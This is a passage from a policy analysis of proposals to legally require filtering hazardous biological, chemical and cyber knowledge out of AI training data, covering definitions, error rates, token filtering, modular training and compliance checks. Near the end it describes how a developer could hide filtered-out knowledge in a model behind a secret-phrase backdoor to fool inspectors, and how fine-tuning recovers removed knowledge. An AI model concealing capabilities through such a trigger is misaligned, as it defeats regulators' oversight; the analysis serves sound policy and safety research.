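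They also want the rules to leave little room for subjective judgement, and they criticise existing US policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Yet their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to let a model learn certain things. They expect the Board to replace that phrase with named virus families, data types and quantities, but this is the hard part of the definition and it has not been done. The difficulty of classifying data by capability instead of by pathogen also came up in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026), a podcast in which two of them discussed the proposal.

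Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and offer the levels partly as hypotheses for others to check. Their main assumption is that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its data, so that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the sequences in BDL-1 may belong at a much higher level, and Bloomfield and colleagues say the scheme would then need revision. Nobody knows how much data each level would cover, either. Pannu thought 99 percent was a pretty good guess for the share at BDL-0, but said she had no numbers to base it on.

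Outbreaks are a harder problem. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a March 2026 blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, tests this plan against the COVID-19 pandemic. Early measurements of how spike mutations affected binding and antibody escape might have been classified as BDL-3 or even BDL-4. Chinese researchers shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how large the outbreak would become.

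A filtering mandate for language models could borrow less from this proposal than it might seem, because the levels control who may obtain newly created data and don't cover the decades of published papers on which language models train. Pannu told Axios that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude aren't the concern. Still, the proposal shows that specialists can write a definition with recognisable categories, which answers the strongest version of the objection, that no definition is possible. They still lack evidence that the categories are the right ones.

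### What an easy case looks like

Child sexual abuse material is the usual counterexample, because filtering it raises almost none of these difficulties. It is illegal whatever anyone plans to do with it. A company can compare the files in its dataset with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified, so it needn't judge each match afresh.

The U.S. Senate bill *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) takes its definition of child sexual abuse material directly from federal criminal law. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to publish a framework for detecting, removing and reporting this material in datasets that developers scrape from the web. Companies that followed the framework would be protected from lawsuits over that work, unless they were grossly negligent or worse. The sponsors are targeting "known"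 material, according to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025).

But the framework would be voluntary. As of June 2026, LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) showed no action on the bill since the day the senators introduced it and it was referred to a committee. So even where nobody disputes the definition or defends the content, the sponsors proposed encouragement rather than a duty. Advocates of a mandate for biology would be asking Congress to go further in a much harder case.

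Matching against known files doesn't work for biology either. It can detect abuse images because copies of an image resemble one another, but a dangerous protocol remains usable after translation or paraphrase, and someone can write a new version that matches no known file. Criminal law also doesn't supply a definition of the hazardous material, since owning a virology paper is generally legal.

### How far experts agree on cyber and chemical knowledge

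The best measurement of expert disagreement comes from cybersecurity. In *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), three security researchers rated 430 software vulnerabilities by how much work would remain for an attacker who had a minimal demonstration of the flaw. The scale ran from 1 (the demonstration merely shows that the flaw exists) to 4 (it's practically a working attack). The raters had detailed instructions and, on average, more than five years of experience. Pairs of raters gave the same score 52.5 percent of the time, and agreed on whether a vulnerability was safe (1 or 2) or risky (3 or 4) 82.4 percent of the time.

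That means two qualified people disagreed more than one time in six about whether an item was safe. This is tolerable for a research benchmark, because a majority vote settles the label, but under a law that imposes fines, a company and its regulator could disagree in good faith about a lot of material.

The ratings did, however, correspond to how much a demonstration helped in building an attack. Saebo and colleagues gave AI models the demonstrations and asked them to build working attacks. With a demonstration rated 4, one DeepSeek model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without it. With a demonstration rated 3, it succeeded on 17 of 24, compared with 14. So in cybersecurity, researchers can measure fairly directly how much material contributes to a dangerous capability, by running attacks on an isolated network. Nobody can responsibly do the same with a pathogen. The ratings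 also applied to requests to a model, which are easier to judge than documents in a corpus, such as a programming manual that explains a whole class of attacks so that readers can avoid them.

Chemistry looks better at first, because governments have already agreed on lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them. *SciHazard*, a 2026 safety benchmark, uses those schedules, together with American lists of dangerous pathogens and controlled drugs, to look up how hazardous each substance is. It then combines that with a judgement of purpose, from defensive work to explicit weaponisation. Labels from a committee of language models matched those of human experts almost perfectly, at 0.96 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. (That measure gives partial credit for near misses, so it isn't comparable with the 52.5 percent for cybersecurity.)

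The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention list substances, which isn't enough to identify hazardous documents. A document that names a nerve agent may be a guide to treating its victims. The schedules also omit chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, because industry uses so much of it. A law that copied the schedules would have clear wording, but developers would still have to judge what each document was for.

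High agreement can also mean that people are answering an easier question. In *BioDisclose*, another 2026 benchmark, human annotators agreed strongly (0.93 on a similar scale) about how much biomedical detail a model's answer disclosed, but people can agree that a passage is detailed without agreeing that it's dangerous. The automated evaluator's most consequential errors came at the boundary between extensive background and usable detail, which is where a filtering law would have to draw its line.

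Developers also differ in what their models refuse. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers. The models refused from 5.6 to 96.4 percent of the 398 questions that SecureBio thinks they should decline for ordinary users, and only ten questions drew consistent refusals from every model. Much of this variation is presumably because some companies care less about refusals. But the cautious companies differ too, since Anthropic's models more often refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

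### The dilemma of publishing the list

Even if a panel of experts agreed on a list of hazardous material, a more precise list would make it easier for developers to comply, but people looking for dangerous material would also want to read it.

Marshall and colleagues faced a small version of this problem. Most of the 52 models always answered questions on one theme in the study's most dangerous set, and even the four most cautious models answered up to 83 percent of them. For safety, the researchers published the finding but called the theme only "CA-1". They plan to share the benchmark with AI developers, who will then be able to identify the theme, but no one else will be able to check the finding.

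An older example shows that naming a topic can reveal sensitive information. In 1940, physicists outside Germany withheld a paper showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a nuclear reactor. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks of restricting AI, recounts that German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. A public list of sensitive subjects that included "neutron absorption in carbon" would have prompted them to measure it again.

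Sharing the classifier that filters out hazardous documents, instead of the list, doesn't solve this. An attacker would only need to run it over a copy of the web and save whatever it flagged.

The natural compromise is to publish broad categories and show the details only to vetted developers. Publishing the categories would do little harm, since anyone interested in biological weapons already knows that transmissibility matters. But companies that publish their whole training process, as some open-source developers do, would have to leave out the filtering details. The government might also have to reveal details to enforce the rule, because a company accused of leaving a forbidden document in its corpus would want to know which one.

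Governments have faced this problem before. Mark and Scher note that American officials often deal with leaks administratively, because a public trial could confirm or reveal further secrets. In 1979, though, the government persuaded a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter about the sources.

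### From removing hazards to removing opinions

A confidential list also gives power to whoever updates it. Critics worry that a regulator who can order developers to remove hazardous biology could later add other subjects. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that methods for aligning AI (getting it to behave as people intend) are themselves dual-use, because a government could stretch the meaning of harmful content, perhaps under the pretext of national security. They consider filtering the most laborious method to misuse, since the censor needs control of the whole training process. It also has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat a fact it never learned unless somebody teaches it later or supplies it in the prompt. A censor would need only keywords to remove a historical event and could remove a point of view with a good classifier.

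China's government already treats political content as a safety risk. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require output to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image. Its numerical limits on unwanted training data also cover political material. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that Chinese companies begin by filtering out problematic information and compiling keywords. Regulators reportedly also require a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Western chatbots show signs of self-censorship when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because the public text they were trained on had already been censored.

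This shows that filtering works for censorship, but it doesn't show that a biosecurity law leads to it. China didn't need such a law first. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government that wants to control what its citizens read can also ban foreign models, as China has done. They don't want alignment research to stop, either.

The worry about censorship is stronger for filtering than for refusals, because a user can see a refusal and complain about it, but a model that never learned something gives no sign that anything is missing. If the detailed list of filtered material is also confidential, the public may not notice when it grows. The list will need to grow because biology changes faster than statutes, so a legislature would probably delegate the updating to an agency. The list could then become broader than anyone voted for, even if no official intended to censor.

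### American free-speech law

Opponents of a filtering mandate in the United States would probably challenge it in court under the First Amendment. The first dispute would be over whether choosing training data counts as speech. Barthold (2026) argues that it does in *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a recent Supreme Court case about editorial control, and says the same right to editorial control protects how AI firms select data. The AI company xAI has made a similar claim in challenging a Colorado law, according to R Street's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think*.

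The claim is open to doubt because an editor reads what she prints, while a developer runs a program over trillions of tokens that nobody will read. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers discuss them, but not the weights, which only instruct a machine. They were writing about licensing models and keeping research secret, so their analysis applies to training data only by analogy. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether software is speech.

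If the choice is protected, a mandate would probably face strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. A filtering rule selects documents by their content, so it's hard to see how it could qualify for the more lenient test applied to laws that regulate only when, where or how people speak. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

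Preventing biological attacks would very likely count as a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching two designated terrorist groups even peaceful skills, such as conflict resolution. The government didn't have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States.

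The definition of hazardous material also affects whether a law is narrowly tailored. A law fails this test if it restricts far more speech than it needs to, as a broad filter that removes ordinary virology could. It can also fail by covering too little, and opponents would surely point out that the removed papers remain in libraries and in models trained abroad. The Supreme Court has said that a law needn't be perfectly tailored, so neither argument is certain to win. Still, a vague or clumsy definition would be a nuisance for engineers in any country, and in the United States it could be enough to invalidate the whole statute.

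A duty to disclose is legally safer but still carries some risk. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) describes how American lawmakers, unable to ban most misinformation, turned to transparency rules. But Sokhansanj and Arnold warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that state laws requiring AI firms to disclose information may violate the First Amendment too, and California is an early test.

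### Narrow lists, expert bodies and judicial review

The most direct safeguard against abuse that supporters of a mandate can offer is to write a short list of subjects into the statute, so that only the legislature can extend it. This would partly satisfy FIRE, an American free-speech group, which warns that AI laws can push developers to suppress lawful output and wants any new rules to be narrow, precise and aimed at conduct. A fixed list is the best protection against gradual expansion, but it would become outdated because newly discovered hazards could not be added until Congress acted.

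An expert body such as the Pathogen Data Board could update the list faster. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter, neither hostile to scientists nor run by the agencies that fund them. They insist on this because when the National Institutes of Health set up committees to control access to human genetic data, decisions could take months, and scientists complained that some decisions seemed to target disfavoured lines of research. The committees drew that complaint even though they were protecting patients' privacy and had no political purpose. Expertise alone wouldn't prevent similar complaints, so Bloomfield and colleagues also want deadlines and appeals.

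American courts would probably insist on judicial review if developers needed a regulator's approval before training or releasing a model. Mark and Scher explain that in a licensing system that affects speech, the government must generally set clear standards, decide promptly, allow an appeal to a court and bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

An appeal helps only if somebody brings one, though. A developer told to delete a disputed paper has little reason to appeal, since it loses almost nothing by complying and could be fined for resisting. The scientist who wrote the paper has more reason to object but may never learn of the deletion, and users are unlikely to notice the omission. Judicial review would therefore work better if scientists and publishers could challenge entries themselves, which would require letting them see the list.

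## Turning a definition into a filtering rule

Even if experts agreed on how to classify every document, a regulator would still have to choose an acceptable error rate, because wherever the developer sets the classifier's threshold, it will let some hazardous documents through and remove some harmless ones. Anthropic could pick the threshold that suited it in its own filtering experiment, but a law that punishes bad filtering has to specify how much error counts as a violation.

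### Recall, precision and a billion documents

The usual measures of a filter are simple fractions:

- Recall = hazardous documents removed ÷ all hazardous documents in the corpus
- Precision = hazardous documents removed ÷ all documents removed
- False-positive rate = harmless documents removed ÷ all harmless documents in the corpus

Suppose a corpus contains one billion documents, of which one million (0.1 percent) are hazardous. The developer can set its classifier to be strict or lenient.

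| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hazardous documents missed | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | about 10 million | about 1 million |
| Precision | about 9% | about 44% |

The strict setting correctly keeps 99 percent of harmless documents. But more than nine in ten of the documents it removes are harmless, because harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1.

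Going from a lenient filter to a strict one catches another 150,000 hazardous documents but also removes another 9 million harmless ones, or 60 for each extra hazardous one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed hazardous document does and how much a lost harmless one was worth. The definition of hazardous material specifies neither, so somebody has to make a value judgement and express it as a number.

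Ten million documents is only 1 percent of this corpus, and a developer would hardly notice losing a random 1 percent. But the harmless documents a classifier removes by mistake are mostly ones that look hazardous, so virology and immunology would lose far more than 1 percent of their documents, while cookery would lose almost none.

Precision depends on the corpus as well as the filter. If 1 percent of the documents were hazardous instead of 0.1 percent, the strict setting's precision would rise from 9 to about 49 percent with the same classifier. A law that demanded a minimum precision would therefore, perversely, be easier to satisfy for a company with a larger share of hazardous documents in its corpus. The false-positive rate doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on that share.

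Recall doesn't have this problem either, but it is hard to measure because it requires knowing how many hazardous documents there are. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the hypothetical corpus would contain about ten hazardous ones, too few to tell a filter with 95 percent recall from one with 80 percent. Recall also gives a vague forum post the same weight as a complete protocol, so a filter could score well and still miss the worst material.

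An audit can show how often a classifier overrates harm without showing how much harmful text it misses. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on aligning models from the start of pretraining, audited a classifier that rates text for harm in general, from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). In a sample that was rated again, only about 3 percent of the documents first rated 5 kept that rating, and 98 percent of those first rated 4 got a lower score. The classifier rarely gave severe documents a 3 or 4, since only three of 1,000 documents with those ratings turned out to be severe. But the audit covered only documents rated 3 or more, so it provides no estimate of how much harmful text the classifier had passed as safe, which is the most important number for a law on weapons knowledge.

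In the same corpus, higher-quality documents appeared two to seven times, and each copy received the rating of the original. One wrong rating of a good scientific paper could therefore put seven copies of it into the training data. A regulator would have to decide whether to count that as one miss or seven.

Even if 95 percent recall is enough for one generation of models, it might be too low for the next. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need increasingly extensive filtering.

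### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A rule must also specify whether developers have to remove whole documents, as the Deep Ignorance filter did, or only the dangerous parts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested a finer method that scores each token separately and removes only those it flags.

They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They wanted a model with as little knowledge of medicine as possible and as much of everything else, especially biology, the most closely related subject. They took their definition of medicine mostly from the topics in medical exams. It included virology, immunology and human physiology, and left out psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy. Someone else could easily have defined medicine differently, even though it is an established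 academic subject.

Labelling millions of single tokens by hand is impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They picked out about 600 medical features. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second condition was meant to catch whole phrases, so that "insert the" would be labelled along with "catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier, which needed less compute, on these labels and ran it over the corpus, a collection of educational web pages.

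They tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. With masking, the model still reads the token as context but isn't trained to predict it. With removal, a meaningless placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees the original.

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found that the largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one 30th. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

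The advantage comes from how medical text is spread across documents. About 77 percent of the documents contained some medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of all documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing them also discarded the non-medical half. It also left in all the medical passages in documents that weren't mainly about medicine.

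The gap between 7,000 and 30 overstates the practical difference, though, because it measures how well a model predicts medical text, which is exactly what masking and removal act on. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The methods differed more clearly on open-ended questions. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model gave a vague answer about food poisoning, while the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

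Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions, while scores on other sciences and the humanities stayed about the same. Rathi and Radford also trained 521-million-parameter models at thresholds that filtered from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens. They found that token filtering could remove as much medicine as document filtering with less harm to biology performance.

Glarou and Jaggi later used token removal as a baseline in their own experiments, with weaker results. At about one billion parameters, token filtering worsened performance on medical questions 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, but also worsened performance on biology questions 2.3 times as much. Token filtering therefore seems stronger rather than more precise, although they tested only one setting at that size and didn't match the two methods for how much medical content they removed. An attacker needed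 about 2.2 times as many tokens of medical text to undo token filtering as to undo document filtering, compared with nearly nine times as many in Rathi and Radford's largest models. Token filtering is probably better, but a regulatory impact assessment shouldn't use a factor of 7,000.

### Bad labels, late filtering and refusals

Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping labels at random and training models on the results. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the rate was high. Their best token classifier still failed to match 11 percent of its target labels, so a better one could make filtering much more effective.

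Lowering the threshold can partly compensate for a bad classifier. Even if the classifier then removes nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text, a big enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. But filtering this aggressively lowered performance in every area. A regulator therefore faces a tradeoff, because the safest setting for a poor classifier also removes the most harmless text. A large company can make up some of the loss with a larger model, but a small one may not be able to.

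Filtering was also roughly ten times less effective when it started 40 percent of the way through training. A developer that filtered only the later stages could truthfully report that it had filtered its pretraining data, so a rule would need to specify when filtering must start.

Some critics of filtering worry that a model can't learn to refuse requests about a danger if its pretraining data didn't cover that danger. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with masking did slightly worse than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

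Their explanation is that the model only has to detect unfamiliar words, which is easier than judging whether a familiar subject is dangerous. However, the filtered models were poor at telling one medical field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer could teach such a model to refuse all of virology but would struggle to make it refuse only part of it. Still, the result removes one reason to think that a filtering mandate would undermine other safeguards, provided the filter works on tokens and removes them completely.

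### From medicine to weapons

These numbers are not a reliable forecast for weapons knowledge in a frontier model, because the largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters and a frontier model has far more. Filtering became more effective as models got larger, and in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters on subjects including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few more that it finds with a search tool.

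Medical text is also common. If 18 percent of documents belong to the target subject, a filter with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate has a precision of about 95 percent. In the invented corpus, where one document in a thousand was hazardous, the same filter has a precision of about 9 percent. Serious weapons knowledge is presumably closer to the second case. It also has no exam syllabus to define it, and the earlier evidence on niche topics was discouraging.

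Rathi and Radford labeled their data using language models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company building the most capable model in the world can't do that, though it can use its previous model, and perhaps that is good enough. They also point out that their classifier detects knowledge of a subject, whereas a regulator cares about what a model can do. Some text may improve a dangerous ability without looking relevant to it. They say this kind of filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

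Resistance to fine-tuning may not carry over to other kinds of model either. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* found that fine-tuning could reverse filtering with relatively few resources in the models it studied. Its researchers considered this hazardous enough to withhold the models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. A single error rate for both text and biological models would therefore be hard to defend.

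### How a statute could freeze a technique

Critics also object that a statute naming a technique would hold developers to it after a better one appears. Parliaments amend laws slowly, and filtering research has moved fast. A legislator who read the Deep Ignorance paper in August 2025 would naturally have drafted a duty to remove hazardous *documents*, which would have looked dated within about six months. A developer that blanks out three sentences of a virology paper and trains on the rest has kept a document that the law required it to remove. One that uses masking hasn't even removed the sentences, since they remain in the model's input.

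A more careful drafter might have avoided that problem by writing "hazardous material". That wording would still not solve the problem raised by the method of removable parts that Anthropic and AE Studio published in July 2026, because the method works by training on the dangerous text.

Roland and colleagues call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. For each dual-use subject, they add a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on a virology paper, the virology module is switched on and always learns from the paper, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. Virology knowledge collects in the module, so the developer can later delete the module or switch it on for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 versions of the model, one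 for each combination of modules.

In the main test, the researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language used as a harmless example of specialist knowledge. Deleting a module removed knowledge of that module's subject about as well as filtering did. Both methods resisted a fine-tuning attack, but the attack used only about half a million tokens of the deleted subject, and the researchers expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of that knowledge. Producing five versions of the model by filtering took five times as much training as producing them by deleting modules.

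The result most relevant to a mandate came when Roland and colleagues repeated the test with only half the data labelled, a crude imitation of a filter with poor recall. The filtered model performed as well on the supposedly removed subjects as an unfiltered model that had done 85 percent of its training. With GRAM the figure was 60 percent. A filter has no effect on documents it fails to recognise, but the researchers think that once a GRAM module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

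If a duty to filter means keeping hazardous material out of the training data, a developer who trains a model this way breaches it as soon as training starts. Deleting the module before release wouldn't cure the breach, because the violation lies in what the developer trained on. The developer also couldn't argue that only the deleted module had learned from the hazardous text, because in the 800-million-parameter experiment, dual-use text also updated the main part of the model about half the time.

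The breach matters in practice because the company has a complete model on its servers until it deletes the module, and a thief who took that model would get the virology too. A filtered model has no such module to steal. For an open-weight release the difference mostly disappears, since the public would receive a model without the module. It would be odd to prohibit such a release while permitting a filtered model that had learned more virology because its filter missed half the papers.

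Glarou and Jaggi's method would face a similar problem, because it uses some of the removed documents to train the model against the unwanted subject. If the law simply required developers to delete hazardous documents, they would have none left for this training and would get only the weaker protection of filtering alone. But the method also makes classifier errors more harmful, because it can actively train the model against a harmless paper flagged by mistake.

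The objection is weak where it relies on newer methods, because they are unproven. Roland and colleagues tested nothing above 5 billion parameters and measured how well models predict text, not what they can help people do. They also don't know how later training affects the separation between modules. Anthropic says it isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, an attacker still needed only about 2 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model. A legislator could reasonably require filtering, which works today, because the newer methods may never be ready.

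The objection holds even if GRAM fails. In little more than a year, researchers published three serious alternatives to removing documents, and two of them need the material that a filtering law would remove. Future improvements are unlikely to all fit the wording of a 2026 statute. A law that names a technique also gives companies less reason to look for others. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), an analysis of how to regulate frontier AI, argues that detailed rules in general are easier to verify and provide more legal certainty, but that they encourage box-ticking and give companies little incentive to find new ways to comply.

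Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would avoid the problem by regulating results. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argued for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. It said that whether the risks of open models can be mitigated should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", and mentioned modular training as a promising approach. Anthropic has an interest in that approach because it helped develop it, but the argument for testing doesn't rely on it.

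### Leaving the numbers to a standard

Supporters of a mandate can reply that the statute could impose a general duty and let a regulator set the error rates and approved methods in a standard, which is easier to revise than a statute.

Britain has tried this for a related problem. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom require online platforms to use accredited technology to detect terrorist content and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The Act doesn't specify how accurate the technology must be. Instead, a minister approves and publishes minimum standards on Ofcom's advice, and can replace them without a new Act.

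Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) on the standards opened in December 2024 and closed the following March. Ofcom published its advice in May 2026, and the government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September, almost three years after the Act became law. Ofcom's *Annual report on notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* had described this part of the regime as "not active" while the standards were missing. The first version of a standard probably takes the longest, but the whole development from document filtering to GRAM took much less time than Britain needed to produce that first version.

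Surprisingly, Ofcom didn't choose an error rate for the standards. Under the final draft, *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), an assessor grades the developer's written evidence. Each answer earns five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one if it has notable limitations, and otherwise none. A technology needs 80 out of 100 for its performance metrics, at least 40 on every other objective, and 60 overall. The developer must have measured the false-positive rate and shown that the technology suits its intended setting, but the draft sets no maximum for that rate. Ofcom also consulted on an approach built around independent performance testing. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), it decided against making such testing mandatory.

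A fixed number that suits one kind of content and platform may be wrong for another, and the technology keeps changing, so there are good reasons not to set one. But without a fixed number, both the strict and the lenient settings in the invented example could pass if the developer had documented its tests thoroughly. The regulator would have avoided tying developers to one technique by leaving open how many hazardous documents a filter may miss.

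Companies may not welcome that freedom. Another British rule requires "highly effective" age checks without giving a number, and the technology secretary eventually had to ask Ofcom what the phrase meant. Biometric Update's *UK tech secretary asks Ofcom to clarify what highly effective age assurance looks like* argues for a clear benchmark, like the load ratings on tyres. A numerical standard for filtering would give companies a clear benchmark, but it would last only until the standard was next revised.

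Revisions to the standard are a bigger problem for AI developers than for websites, which can install a better age check next month. A change halfway through a training run could leave a developer with an expensive model it can't legally release. The regulator could promise to judge each model by the standard in force when its training began. Developers would then know which standard they had to meet, but some models would be released under one the regulator already considered too weak.

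## Checking compliance from outside the company

A regulator has to check whether a developer stayed within the error rate a standard allows. Critics say outsiders can't do this, because companies keep their training data private and nobody can list a model's training documents by looking at its weights. Whether the critics are right depends mostly on how much outsiders can see, which could range from a paragraph on the company's website to the whole training run.

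### Model cards

Most of what the public knows about filtering comes from model cards and technical reports. Casper and colleagues point out that model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power it used to do so. The share of data removed gives a rough idea of how broad the filter was, and the computing power suggests whether the developer used a keyword list or a large model. "Deep Ignorance" reports both figures, which shows that developers can disclose them.

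A complete model card would still be the company's own account. A company could report removing 8 percent of its corpus without having removed anything, and no reader could tell. Even an accurate figure can mislead, since a developer whose corpus had little biology in it would remove very little, however good its filter was. Specific figures are useful mainly because they commit the company to a claim that someone with better access could later prove false.

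### Membership inference

Inspectors can use membership inference to try to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. A model usually predicts text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it wasn't. So the inspector picks a document, such as a known paper on making a virus more transmissible, and measures how well the model predicts it. It is hard to decide how good the prediction must be to suggest that the model was trained on the document, because some documents are easy for any model to predict.

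In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest known versions of the test at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on random halves of pools of web documents. Some of these reference models had trained on a given document and others hadn't, so the researchers could see how well each group predicted it. They then checked which group the target model's predictions resembled more, using 128 reference models in most tests.

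The test's score is the chance that it ranks a random document from the training data above a random document from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. When each model passed once over the amount of data considered optimal for its size, the best score was 0.699, and the score for the 1-billion-parameter model was only 0.553. The test worked better when training was less typical. A 140-million-parameter model scored 0.753 after one pass over a smaller dataset, and 0.797 after ten passes over a full-sized one. Changing the random order of the training data could also change whether the test classified a particular document as part of that data.

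Of the 1,000 documents that the test flagged most strongly in one model, 713 were in the training data. Half the pool was in the training data, so a random pick of 1,000 would have found about 500. An inspector checking a filter would do much worse, because the filter is supposed to have removed most of what she is looking for. Suppose 5 percent of the hazardous papers on her list are still in the corpus. If the test were as strong as it was for those 1,000 documents, only about 12 percent of the papers it flagged would be there, which would hardly be enough for a regulator to fine anybody.

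Someone checking from outside the company would also have to train dozens of reference models resembling the target on similar data, which isn't feasible for a frontier model. Versions of the test that skip the reference models need less computing, but Hayes and colleagues note that they often barely beat guessing in controlled conditions. Some earlier papers reported scores of around 0.8, but they compared older documents with ones published after the model's training data ended, so their tests may have been detecting the documents' age rather than whether the model had trained on them. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, also reports limited success on pretrained models and much better results on fine-tuned ones.

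An outside inspector can't reliably check whether a document was in the training data by getting the model to recite it. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of 713 documents with meaningful probability, and they estimated that even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts.

Inspectors checking for hazardous material must also decide what counts as the same document. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that a text from outside the training data may overlap heavily with one inside it, while a paraphrase may preserve sensitive information without matching the original. A paraphrased weapons protocol is as dangerous as the original, so an inspector who correctly established that the original was missing from the training data would still know little about whether the model was trained on its contents.

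Testing whole collections of documents is more promising, and the survey describes some researchers moving toward this approach. Weak evidence about each of a thousand virology papers could add up to strong evidence about the whole set. This might catch a company that claimed to filter but never did, provided the inspector had a comparable set of papers that certainly weren't in the corpus. It probably couldn't distinguish a filter that caught 95 percent of the papers from one that caught 80 percent.

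### Capability tests and hidden knowledge

An inspector could instead test the model on the filtered subject. She only needs to be able to ask it questions, and the result bears directly on the danger the legislature is worried about. But a low score doesn't show that the developer filtered anything. The developer may have trained the model to refuse or give wrong answers, or suppressed the knowledge after pretraining. The model may also be weak, like the unfiltered one in Anthropic's experiment.

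A dishonest developer could train a model to show what it learned from data that should have been filtered out only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Researchers call this a backdoor, and an inspector who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find the backdoor by questioning the model.

An inspector with access to a model's weights can run a better test. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, fine-tuning on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking but not filtering. The inspector could therefore question the model about the filtered material, fine-tune it briefly on harmless data, and ask the same questions again. If the knowledge comes back, the model had it all along. Anyone can run this test on an open-weight model, and filtering matters most for those models.

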